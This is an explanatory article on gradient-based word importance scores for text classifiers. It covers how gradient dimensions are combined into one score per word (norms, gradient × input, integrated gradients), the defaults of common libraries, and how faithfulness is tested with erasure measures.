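# Gradient-based word importance scores for language models and the problem of combining gradient dimensions

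## What does a gradient say about a word?

A gradient-based word importance score is a number that estimates how much one word of a text mattered to a neural network's output. The calculation starts from the gradient of the output, which measures how fast the output changes as each of the numbers representing the word changes. Researchers also call these scores feature attributions, input salience or saliency, and apply them mostly to text classifiers, which sort texts into classes such as "positive review" or "toxic comment".

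Word importance scores are usually wanted for debugging. A classifier can do well on its test set by relying on a shortcut, a surface cue that happens to predict the label. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that film review classifiers largely ignored the prose of a review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Accuracy figures don't reveal this kind of shortcut, but reliable word scores would, because the digits would score highest.

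The gradient gives several hundred slopes for each word. Getting a single importance score requires combining them into one number, and the choice of formula can change which word ranks first.

### From a sentence to a probability

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) ran three sentiment classifiers on the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sentence has nine. The classifier then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a vector of numbers that training has adjusted to suit the task. Li and colleagues used embeddings with 60 coordinates, or dimensions, while the smaller standard version of BERT uses 768.

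The network takes the embeddings and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Research on word scores often uses two kinds of network, LSTMs and transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the text one token at a time and updates a running state, with gates that control what it keeps and drops. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, processes all tokens together, and each layer updates every token's vector with information from the others.

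The last step converts the logit z into a probability. With two classes, the usual formula is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns a logit of 0 into 0.5 and a logit of 3 into about 0.95. With more classes, the softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. A generative language model also ends in a softmax, with one logit for every token that could come next.

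### One slope for every coordinate

Write x for all the embeddings of the sentence together and f(x) for the logit of the class "negative". Now raise a single coordinate, say the 17th number in the embedding of "hate", by a small amount h and leave everything else alone. The change in f divided by h, as h shrinks towards zero, is the partial derivative of f with respect to that coordinate:

∂f/∂x_ij = lim (h → 0) of [f(x with x_ij raised by h) − f(x)] / h

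where i numbers the tokens and j the coordinates. If the value is 0.4, raising the coordinate by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.004. A negative value means that the logit falls. The gradient, ∇f, is the collection of all these slopes, and backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the network, computes the whole of it in one backward pass.

In a model with 60 dimensions, the nine tokens of the example have 540 slopes. Sentences in SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences, average 20 tokens according to Bastings and colleagues. BERT has 768 dimensions, so a sentence of that length yields 20 × 768 = 15,360 slopes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the gradient as a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each dimension, whose rows researchers generally reduce to single numbers.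 Li and colleagues did not reduce the rows for their sentiment models. They took the absolute value of each slope and drew a heatmap with one strip of 60 cells per word, which a reader can take in at a glance, but 768 cells per word would be far too many to read this way.

What entitles anyone to treat slopes as importance? The justification is the first-order Taylor approximation. For a small change δ to the embeddings,

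f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ

where the dot stands for multiplying each slope by the change in its own coordinate and adding up the products. If the model is linear, f(x) = w · x + b, the formula is exact for changes of any size, since w · (x + δ) + b is just f(x) + w · δ. The gradient is then the weight vector w, the same for every input, and reading importance off the weights of a linear model is an old and respectable habit.

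Deep networks are far from linear, so their slopes change as the input changes. The function f(x) = x² shows how quickly a linear approximation can worsen as the step grows. At x = 3 the slope is 6. For a step of 0.1, the approximation gives 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. For a step of 2, it gives 21, and the true value is 25. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) note in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that the argument that the gradient reflects the model holds for linear models, but for other models it covers only a first-order approximation.

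### Flat regions

The approximation can also mislead even when it is perfectly accurate. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, which correctly shows that a tiny change to x would not affect the output, but the output's whole value is still due to x.

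This is saturation, and it can occur in many parts of a network. The sigmoid flattens at both ends, as does tanh, a similar curve that LSTMs use internally. Saturation also occurs in the final conversion from logit to probability. By the chain rule, the slope of the probability p equals the slope of the logit times p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.048 when p is 0.95, and about 0.0003 at a logit of 8. So the more confident the classifier, the smaller all the slopes of its probability. With two classes and a sigmoid, the harm is limited because every slope in the sentence shrinks by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the words unchanged.

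Saturation inside the network is a bigger problem, because it can shrink the gradients for some tokens but not others. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) studies this in LSTMs whose construction is known and which work by counting symbols. Networks with different degrees of saturation classified strings identically, and three of them differed by less than 0.001 in the constant that scales their counters. But gradient methods produced visibly different heatmaps for the same four-letter string.

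The sentence about the movie and its plot comes from a test of an ordinary trained model, a plain recurrent network without gates that was the simplest of Li and colleagues' three classifiers. The large slopes were all on "the plot is interesting", and none were on "I hate the movie". Yet the network correctly labelled the sentence very negative. Given only "though the plot is interesting", it confidently answered positive, so the first clause must have determined the negative label despite its small slopes. Li and colleagues suggest that first derivatives are too rough an approximation for highly non-linear cases, but the experiment does not show whether saturation in particular was the cause. On the same sentence, their LSTM did have its large slopes on the first clause.

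### From pixels to words

The method was used on other data before it was applied to text. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defines the explanation of a single prediction as the gradient of the class probability, for any kind of classifier. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to deep image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear model, the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel, so they treated the deep network as linear near a given image and used the slopes as weights. A pixel with a large slope needs to change very little to move the class score a lot. A colour pixel consists of three numbers and so has three slopes, which they already had to combine into one score. They kept the largest in absolute value.

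Simonyan and colleagues had some evidence that the maps highlighted the right parts of an image. With a colour-segmentation step added, the maps located objects with a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 competition, although the network was trained without labels for object position. The winning entry, which was trained with position labels, had an error rate of 29.9%.

A year later, *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014) applied the technique to film reviews, using the gradients to select sentences for a summary. A follow-up, *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014), tested the selections by keeping at most a fifth of each review's sentences and passing them to a second, much simpler classifier. It reached 82.84% accuracy, against 83.04% on full reviews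 and 73.20% on sentences chosen at random. The selected sentences clearly carried the sentiment, but these figures don't show whether the original network relied on them, because they measure the second classifier's accuracy.

A word, unlike the brightness of a pixel, cannot be changed slightly. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, name this discreteness as the reason why methods from computer vision are hard to apply directly to language. Embeddings formally get around the problem by giving the network continuous inputs, which make differentiation possible. But the 2014 review classifier had a vocabulary of 29,493 entries, so only that many points in its embedding space represented anything. A point slightly away from "hate" is not the embedding of any word. The gradient describes small moves to such points, but the edits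 people care about, such as deleting "hate" or replacing it with "love", are jumps to another word's embedding or out of the vocabulary altogether. The first-order approximation is not guaranteed to be accurate over such distances.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A word's importance can mean either how much the output would change if the word's embedding changed slightly, or how much the word actually contributed to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with a linear model of capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the final capital is much more sensitive to the second investment. But if an investor puts 100,000 into the first and 2,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000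 to the final capital and the second contributes 20,000. The two rankings are opposite, but both are correct because one measures sensitivity and the other measures contribution.

In the linear case, each slope measures sensitivity, and multiplying it by the value of its input gives that input's contribution. For a token, the same operation, called gradient × input, is the dot product of the token's gradient and its embedding. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, therefore use the length of the gradient to measure sensitivity, and gradient × input or integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path, to measure what each word contributed. They use the word "saliency" only for contribution, but most other papers use it for both, which often causes confusion. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in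 NLP*, illustrate the distinction with images: a gradient shows how to make an image more like a cat, which is different from what makes it a cat.

For words, contribution is harder to define than sensitivity because it requires a baseline that represents the word's absence. Zero is a natural baseline for an investment, but it is much less clear that an embedding full of zeros represents the absence of a word. Sensitivity needs no baseline because it measures only the effect of small changes to the embedding, but it can miss a word's importance where the model's output is locally flat. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from their survey of the field that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want papers to report the assumptions together with the scores.

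The choice of method can change what a developer concludes about a model. Bastings and colleagues show a review sentence from SST-2 in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from the length of BERT's gradient, the lowest from gradient × input, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected the classifier of associating certain actors with good reviews could find that suspicion supported or refuted, depending on the method. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. Some may also be error, but we can't tell how much from the three scores alone.

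### Faithful and plausible explanations

Judging an explanation to be wrong requires a standard. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people.

An explanation can look convincing and still be wrong about what the model used, as the review classifier with the rating shortcut shows. Suppose a review reads "A tired, boring sequel. 3 out of 10." If the classifier went by the rating, highlights on "tired" and "boring" would be false, though nearly everyone would accept them. The correct highlights, on "3" and "10", would look like a malfunction. Odd-looking scores are therefore ambiguous. Lyu and colleagues observe that if an explanation shows a sentiment classifier relying on "the" and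 "a" instead of "awesome" and "great", either the classifier really does so or the explanation is wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model reached it. They also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. By this standard, Li and colleagues' result for "I hate the movie" is evidence only of plausibility, since the slopes peaked at "hate", the word a person would have picked. Their result for the longer sentence is better evidence, though it went against the method, because they removed a clause and observed what the model did.

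Faithfulness in this sense has no agreed formal definition. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some input, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which texts, rather than whether it is faithful. Since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, researchers use proxies such as erasure tests, which remove the highly scored words and measure the change in the output. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

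## How is a gradient vector turned into one score per word?

An aggregation rule combines all the slopes for one token into a single number. The common rules are simple, but an invented example shows how much their scores can differ. Suppose a classifier with two-dimensional embeddings is given a review containing "dull", "film" and "plot". The output is the logit of the class "negative".

| | dull | film | plot |
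|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 0) | (0.5, −0.25) | (1, 0.9) |
| Gradient | (1.5, 0) | (1.2, 1.2) | (2, −2) |
| L2 norm | 1.50 | 1.70 | 2.83 |
| L1 norm | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Largest absolute slope | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Coordinate sum | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The L2 norm ranks "plot" first and "dull" last. Gradient × input uses the same slopes but ranks "dull" first, with ten times the score of "film", and "plot" last.

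### Norms and the largest possible change

The L2 norm is the length of the gradient vector. For a token with gradient g = (g₁, …, g_d), where d is the number of dimensions,

‖g‖₂ = √(g₁² + … + g_d²)

which for "film" is √(1.44 + 1.44) ≈ 1.70. The first-order approximation gives this length a meaning. If the token's embedding changes by δ, the output changes by about g · δ. Among all changes of length 1, this product is largest when δ points in the same direction as g, and it then equals the length of g. So the L2 norm is the largest first-order change that a step of length 1 can cause. It is safer to read the 2.83 for "plot" as a rate for small steps: a step of length 0.01 can raise the logit by about 0.028.

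Some papers, such as *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (Gholizadeh and Zhou, 2021), leave out the square root, so the scores of all the tokens add up to the squared length of the whole text's gradient. Squaring keeps the ranking the same but widens the gaps. "Plot" has 47% of the total with lengths and 61% with squared lengths, so a heatmap of squared lengths looks more clear-cut.

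The L1 norm adds up the absolute slopes:

‖g‖₁ = |g₁| + … + |g_d|

The L1 norm of the gradient is the largest first-order change when every coordinate may move by at most 1. Raising each coordinate with a positive slope by 1 and lowering each one with a negative slope by 1 produces this change. For "plot" that means moving by (1, −1), which changes the logit by 2 + 2 = 4. This limit allows a much larger move than a step of length 1, especially in high dimensions. Moving all 768 coordinates of a BERT embedding by 1 is a step of length √768, or about 28.

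The two norms can rank words differently when one word's gradient is concentrated in a few dimensions and another's is spread across many. A gradient with one nonzero slope of 3 and a gradient with nine slopes of 1 both have an L2 norm of 3, but their L1 norms are 3 and 9. The L1 norm also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient of "film" becomes (1.70, 0), so its L1 norm falls from 2.4 to 1.70 while its L2 norm stays at 1.70. The L2 norm is therefore the natural choice if we assume that the model's individual coordinates have no meaning of their own.

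A third norm keeps only the largest absolute slope, as Simonyan and colleagues did for pixels. Xplique, a software library for explaining image models, still uses this norm. It is less common for text, where it would ignore 767 of BERT's 768 slopes. In the example, it ranks "film" last because that word's effect comes from two moderate slopes.

### Two rules called "mean"

The signed mean is the average of the slopes, (g₁ + … + g_d)/d. It ranks words the same way as the coordinate sum, because every token has the same number of dimensions. The sum is the slope in the direction (1, …, 1), which measures how fast the output changes when every coordinate rises by the same amount. For "plot", raising both coordinates by 0.01 changes the logit by +0.02 through one coordinate and −0.02 through the other. Its score is therefore zero, although it has the steepest slopes of the three words.

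The direction (1, …, 1) has no special meaning in an embedding space, because the signs of the coordinates are arbitrary. If a network's first layer multiplies the embeddings by weights, as an LSTM's does, we can reverse the sign of the second coordinate in every embedding, and of the weights that multiply it, without changing the output for any text. But the gradient of "plot" is now (2, 2) and that of "film" is (1.2, −1.2), so the sum for "plot" has changed from 0 to 4 and the sum for "film" from 2.4 to 0. The norms haven't changed, and neither has gradient × input, because the second coordinate changed sign in both the embedding and the gradient. The sum can't be a good measure of what the model used if it can reverse the order of two words when the model's behaviour is the same.

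In BERT the signed mean is even less informative. After adding position information to the token embeddings, BERT normalises each token's vector, which includes subtracting the average of its coordinates. Adding the same amount to every coordinate therefore has no effect on the output. If the gradient is taken before this step, its signed mean is exactly zero for every token, and any differences between words are rounding error.

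"Mean" can also refer to the mean of the absolute slopes, which is the L1 norm divided by d. This version ranks words in the same order as the L1 norm and has none of these problems. In the example, it gives 0.75, 1.2 and 2, while the signed mean gives 0.75, 1.2 and 0. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) uses "mean" for the signed version.

Zaman and Belinkov (2022) report both versions as "mean" in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They tested whether the scores for an English sentence correlate with the scores for its translation, using multilingual relatives of BERT. Two of their methods were saliency, which returns absolute slopes, and guided backpropagation, which returns signed ones. Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only at ReLU units, and these models have none, so both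 methods used the same underlying slopes. With L2 aggregation, both had a correlation of 0.5664. With "mean" aggregation, the correlation was 0.5676 for saliency and 0.0026 for guided backpropagation. The near-zero correlation is about what one would expect from rounding error, but it does not prove that rounding error was the cause.

### Multiplying by the embedding

For a token with gradient g and embedding e, gradient × input is

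g · e = g₁e₁ + … + g_d e_d

The score g · e estimates how much the logit would fall if the word's embedding e were set to zero. That change is δ = −e, so by the first-order approximation the logit should change by about −g · e. The estimated fall is 3.0 for "dull", 0.3 for "film" and 0.2 for "plot". A negative score would mean an estimated rise.

The dot product also equals the length of the gradient times the length of the embedding times the cosine of the angle between them. For "dull", the two vectors point the same way, so the cosine is 1 and the score is 1.5 × 2 = 3. For "plot", they are about 87 degrees apart, so the score is small even though the gradient norm is 2.83. The model is very sensitive to changes in the embedding of "plot", but mostly to changes that barely move it towards zero.

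For a deep network, the estimate uses the slope at one point to predict the effect of a change as large as the embedding, and the results on BERT are often poor.

Lopardo and colleagues make the contrast between the rules more concrete by deriving the gradient of a simple transformer with one layer. Attention in such a model gives each token a weight and passes on a weighted average of the tokens' information. With a single attention head, their formula for the gradient of token i has the form

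gᵢ = αᵢ (u + sᵢ v)

Here αᵢ is the token's attention weight, u and v are vectors that are the same for every token in the text, and sᵢ measures how much more the token raises the output than the average token does. If a token is close to average, sᵢ is near zero and the gradient is approximately αᵢu. The gradient's norm is then nearly proportional to the token's attention weight, so two different words that are both close to average and have equal attention get nearly equal scores. Gradient × input gives approximately αᵢ(u · eᵢ), which still depends on the token's embedding eᵢ and can be negative. The derivation leaves out the extra layers and most of the non-linear steps of a real transformer, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that the link between gradients and attention may not hold in deeper models.

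### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with an average of slopes. The method needs a baseline b, an input meant to contain no information. It moves all the embeddings together in a straight line from b to the real input x. For coordinate j of token i, the score is

IG_ij = (x_ij − b_ij) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂x_ij dt

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points along the line.

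The earlier example of saturation, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), shows why this helps. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient × input is also zero. But from x = 0 to x = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

In general, the scores of all coordinates of all tokens add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference in output between the real input and the baseline. The usual word score is the sum over the token's coordinates, which preserves this total, while a norm does not. If the three-word classifier is linear and the baseline is zero, the slopes are constant along the path, so integrated gradients equal gradient × input. The products for the separate coordinates are (3, 0) for "dull", (0.6, −0.3) for "film" and (2, −1.8) for "plot". Their sums are 3.0, 0.3 and 0.2, as before. Their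 L2 norms are 3.00, 0.67 and 2.69, and their L1 norms are 3.0, 0.9 and 3.8. So "plot" ranks last by the sum, a close second by the L2 norm and first by the L1 norm. The rankings differ because the sum corresponds to the effect of changing the whole embedding, while the norms also count effects that cancel within a word.

The scores also depend on the baseline. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, an average embedding and random text as candidates for language models. If the padding token in the example has the embedding (0.5, 0.5) and is the baseline for all three words, the scores become 2.25, −0.9 and 0.2. "Film" now counts against the class "negative", whereas before it counted slightly for it. Neither score is wrong, because the first compares "film" with a zero vector and the second compares it with padding. But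 a reader who sees only the heatmap can't tell which baseline was used.

### What a score without a sign leaves out

Norms are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word supported or opposed a class. In a classifier with a single logit, the score for "positive" is the score for "negative" with the opposite sign. Switching classes therefore reverses the sign of every gradient but leaves every norm unchanged, so a heatmap of norms for a review is the same for both classes.

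*Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's model-inspection software, the Learning Interpretability Tool, discusses the review "a sometimes tedious film". Replacing "tedious" with "exciting" changed the classifier's prediction to positive. The signed scores changed substantially, but the L2 norms hardly did. This is reasonable for a measure of sensitivity, since both adjectives could matter equally to the prediction. But the norms don't show which class each word pushed the prediction towards.

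A score's sign is useful only if it reflects the direction of the word's contribution. Lopardo and colleagues compared seven ways of scoring the words of one review. All seven gave "questionable" a score of large magnitude, but only gradient × input and LIME marked its contribution as negative. LIME removes words at random and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. The signed mean could also have been negative, but its sign depends on the arbitrary direction (1, …, 1).

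Positive and negative effects can cancel in a signed score. The score of 0.2 for "plot", for example, is the difference between 2 and 1.8. A small signed score can therefore come from a word that hardly affects the model or from large effects that offset each other. Showing the norm beside the signed score would help distinguish these cases.

### Logit, probability or loss

All these rules start from the gradient of some output, and there are several outputs to choose from. With several classes and a softmax, the logit and the probability may rank words differently, unlike in the case of a single logit. The gradient of the log probability of class c is

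∇ log p_c = ∇z_c − (p₁∇z₁ + p₂∇z₂ + …)

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits of all the classes, including c. The term in brackets is the average gradient of the logits, weighted by their probabilities. Subtracting it removes whatever a word does to all classes alike.

Suppose the example classifier has a second logit for "positive", and that the slopes of "film" for this logit are also (1.2, 1.2). A small change to "film" then changes both logits by the same amount. The L2 norm of the word's gradient is 1.70 if we explain the logit for "negative" but zero if we explain the log probability. The log probability is the better choice for learning why the model preferred one class to the other, while the logit is better for studying what affects one class regardless of the others. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) uses logits by default because the softmax makes each class's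 score depend on all the others.

Using the probability instead of its logarithm multiplies every slope by p_c, which changes the scale but not the ranking within a text.

Another option is the loss, which training minimises. For a classifier, this is usually minus the log probability of the correct label. If the prediction is correct, the norms are the same as for the log probability, and the signed scores have the opposite sign. If the prediction is wrong, the scores explain the correct class rather than the one the model chose. Using the loss also requires knowing the correct label. Zaman and Belinkov note that most earlier studies explained the score of the top class. They tried both, and for the L2 norm of the gradient the two gave almost the same correlations, 0.5664 for the top class and 0.5670 for the loss.

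A generative model produces one token after another, so each input token gets a separate score for every output token. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang et al., 2023) uses the log probability of the whole output, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. An input token's signed gradient × input score for the whole output is therefore the sum of its scores for the individual output tokens. Gradient norms do not add up this way. If "plot" has the gradient (2, −2) for one output token and (−2, 2) for the next, the gradient norm is 2.83 for each output token but zero for the two together.

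### From pieces of words to whole words

So far each word has been a single token, but tokenizers often split words. Miglani and colleagues give the example of "spending", which a tokenizer may split into "sp" and "ending". A score for "sp" is hard to interpret, so many tools aggregate a second time, combining the scores of a word's pieces into one.

The second round can change the result as much as the first. The documentation of Inseq, a Python library for explaining text generation, gives the example of a word split into three pieces with the scores 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1. Inseq's default rule keeps the score with the largest absolute value, which is −0.7. The sum is −0.3, the mean is −0.1 and the maximum is 0.3, so even the sign of the word's score depends on the rule.

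For gradient × input, summing the pieces' scores is the consistent choice. Each score estimates the effect of setting an embedding to zero, and the first-order effect of setting several embeddings to zero is the sum of their separate effects. Summing is also the consistent choice for integrated gradients, where it preserves the total. For the L2 norm, the consistent choice is the square root of the sum of the squared norms, which is the norm of the gradient for all the pieces together. For example, two pieces with norms of 3 and 4 give the word a score of 5.

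Other rules bias the score according to how the tokenizer splits words. Summing the norms would give 7 in this case and favours words with many pieces, which tend to be rare. Averaging has the opposite bias. A word whose two pieces have norms of 4 and 0 gets a score of 2, lower than an unsplit word with a norm of 3.

The same choice comes up for longer units. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) describes a tool that merges token scores into scores for words, sentences or paragraphs to make explanations of long prompts readable. If the token scores are norms, their sum grows with the length of the paragraph, while their average can be low even when one word is decisive.

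### What the software does by default

In practice many users probably rely on their software's default, and the defaults differ.

In Captum, an open-source library for PyTorch models, the basic gradient method, "Saliency", returns the absolute value of every slope and leaves the user to choose how to combine the dimensions. Because the values are absolute, averaging them gives the L1 ranking, not the signed mean. Captum's separate class for language models takes the signed sum over the embedding dimensions, as an author of integrated gradients does, according to a comment in the code. This class explains only log probabilities, and it accepts only integrated gradients and two other methods that multiply gradients by inputs or activations, not the plain gradient.

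By default, Inseq takes the L2 norm and then normalises the scores for all its gradient methods. Integrated gradients scores therefore lose their signs and no longer add up to the difference in output. On the linear version of the three-word example, with a zero baseline, Captum would give integrated gradients scores of 3.0, 0.3 and 0.2, while Inseq would give 3.00, 0.67 and 2.69 before normalisation. Two researchers using integrated gradients could therefore disagree about whether "plot" matters. Users can avoid this by choosing another of Inseq's *aggregation functions* (2023), which include the sum, the mean and the largest absolute value.

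The Learning Interpretability Tool shows scores from the L2 norm, gradient × input and integrated gradients side by side and lets the user choose among them. It uses different colour scales for signed and unsigned scores. Its integrated gradients typically start from a zero baseline and use 5 to 100 steps.

The Python library ferret uses gradient × input on the logits by default, summed over the dimensions. If the user turns off the multiplication by the input, ferret sums the absolute gradients from Captum, which gives the L1 norm. With integrated gradients, the same setting gives a signed sum, because the averaged gradients keep their signs. This sum is the dot product of the averaged gradient with the arbitrary direction (1, …, 1). The baseline for integrated gradients is a row of padding tokens between the usual start and end markers. The library computes scores for class number 1 unless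 the user names another, even if the model predicted a different class.

Interpreto's *Saliency* has the same name as Captum's method, but it multiplies the gradient by the embedding by default. It explains logits and scores whole words by averaging over their pieces. The documentation is vague about how it combines the dimensions, mentioning only a reduction such as a "norm with the embedding".

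| Library | Gradient method | Integrated gradients | Pieces of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Absolute slopes, not combined | Signed sum, for language models | Separate |
| Inseq | L2 norm | L2 norm | Separate, largest absolute score on request |
| Learning Interpretability Tool | L2 norm and gradient × input | Signed score | Separate |
| ferret | Gradient × input, summed | Signed sum | Separate |
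| Interpreto | Gradient × input | Multiplied by the input | Averaged |

Documentation for these settings is sometimes unreliable. Interpreto's API overview lists multiplication by the input as off by default, but the method's own page and the paper by Poché and colleagues list it as on. In Inseq, a code comment describes the default for gradient methods as a sum, but the class that holds their results sets it to the L2 norm.

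## How can one check whether a word score is right?

Different formulas and software defaults can rank the same words differently, and researchers can test the rankings only indirectly. Sarpong and Commey list several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest tests can show that a method is broken. Replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers changes its predictions, so the word scores should change too. Removing a word with a positive score should lower the output. Lyu and colleagues consider such checks reasonable but one-sided, because they can show that a method is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. Some methods also pass certain checks automatically. Integrated gradients scores always add up to the change in output from the baseline, even if individual words have the wrong scores.

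Other tests compare explanations with each other. Zaman and Belinkov compare the scores for a sentence with those for its translation, which assumes that the model treats both languages alike. If the model relies on different cues in each language, faithful scores should differ. Comparing two explanation methods has a similar weakness, because agreement with an unfaithful method does not show that a score is right.

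A more direct check is to use the explanation alone to predict the model's output on new texts, for example by adding up the word scores and comparing the total with a threshold. Lyu and colleagues rate this approach highly, but suitable new texts are hard to produce in large numbers. Most evidence about word scores comes from erasure tests, which remove words from the original texts and need no new ones.

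### Removing the highest-scoring words

Write p(x) for the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x, and r for the highest-scoring words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define two measures:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model loses confidence when the selected words are removed. Low sufficiency means that those words alone are almost enough to maintain its confidence. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score is better, and some later papers reverse the sign.

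Both measures depend on how many words count as "highest-scoring". DeYoung and colleagues use the average number that people marked in each dataset. They also average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and call this average AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve". Many later papers remove one word at a time instead. For a text of N words,

AOPC = (1/N) × the sum, for i = 1 to N, of [p(x) − p(x without the i highest-scoring words)]

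Suppose a classifier gives "dull film with weak plot" a probability of 0.90 for the class "negative". Method A ranks the words "dull", "weak", "plot", "film", "with". Method B ranks them "plot", "film", "dull", "with", "weak". The probabilities below are invented.

| Words removed | Method A: probability | Drop | Method B: probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
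| 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| AOPC | | 0.34 | | 0.17 |

Method A does better because it first removes the two words that matter most, so their effect counts in almost every row. The last row is the same for any ranking because no words are left.

The corresponding version of sufficiency removes the lowest-scoring words first. For method A, the probabilities might be 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.75 and 0.50, an average drop of 0.12.

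Post-hoc accuracy, a coarser measure, is the share of texts for which the model makes the same prediction from the highest-scoring words alone as from the full text. If the test keeps two words, the model predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.86 from method A's words, "dull" and "weak", and with a probability of, say, 0.55 from method B's words, "film" and "plot". Both count as successes because the prediction is still "negative", although method B's words barely support it.

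Erasure tests also assume that each word contributes independently. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", and either is enough for a negative prediction, removing one has no effect even though the classifier uses both. Lyu and colleagues also point out that an erasure test treats one kind of explanation, the effect of removing words, as the truth about the model. This favors methods that compute their scores by removing words.

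### Texts unlike the training data

The main flaw of erasure tests is that they feed the model texts unlike its training data, such as "Film with plot". The model's confidence may therefore drop because the text is strange rather than because a useful word is missing. Harbecke (2021) notes in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* that a classifier might even treat the broken grammar as evidence for a class.

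Many tests replace words with a mask token, a placeholder BERT saw during its original training, instead of deleting them. This keeps the positions of the other words but doesn't remove the problem. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes a hypothetical BERT model fine-tuned to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. An erasure test would replace each word with the mask token, so every result would depend on the model's output for that token. But the dictionary has no mask tokens, so fine-tuning could not have taught the model what to predict for one. The output would depend largely on the model's starting weights and training settings, which nobody expects a word score to reflect.

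Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this can distort the results. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, or had those tokens removed. Complete texts went to the original classifier. For texts without the top tokens, a wrapper around the classifier set the confidence in the predicted class to zero.

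On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.03 to 0.73. The accuracy measure on complete texts stayed at 58.4, and the explanations of those texts didn't change. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen tokens reached 0.65, while LIME, the best method without it, reached 0.09. The experiment shows that comprehensiveness can change greatly when neither the predictions nor the explanations of real texts change. It doesn't show how large the distortion usually is, because an ordinary classifier has no such wrapper.

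One remedy is to retrain the model after removing the words. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), Madsen, Meade and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens, retrained the model, computed new scores and repeated the process. If the scores are faithful, performance should fall faster than with random masking. They tested four kinds of score on eight datasets and found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. But a retrained model may learn to use cues that the original ignored, so the test can't establish which words the original used.

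### Why AOPC cannot be compared across models

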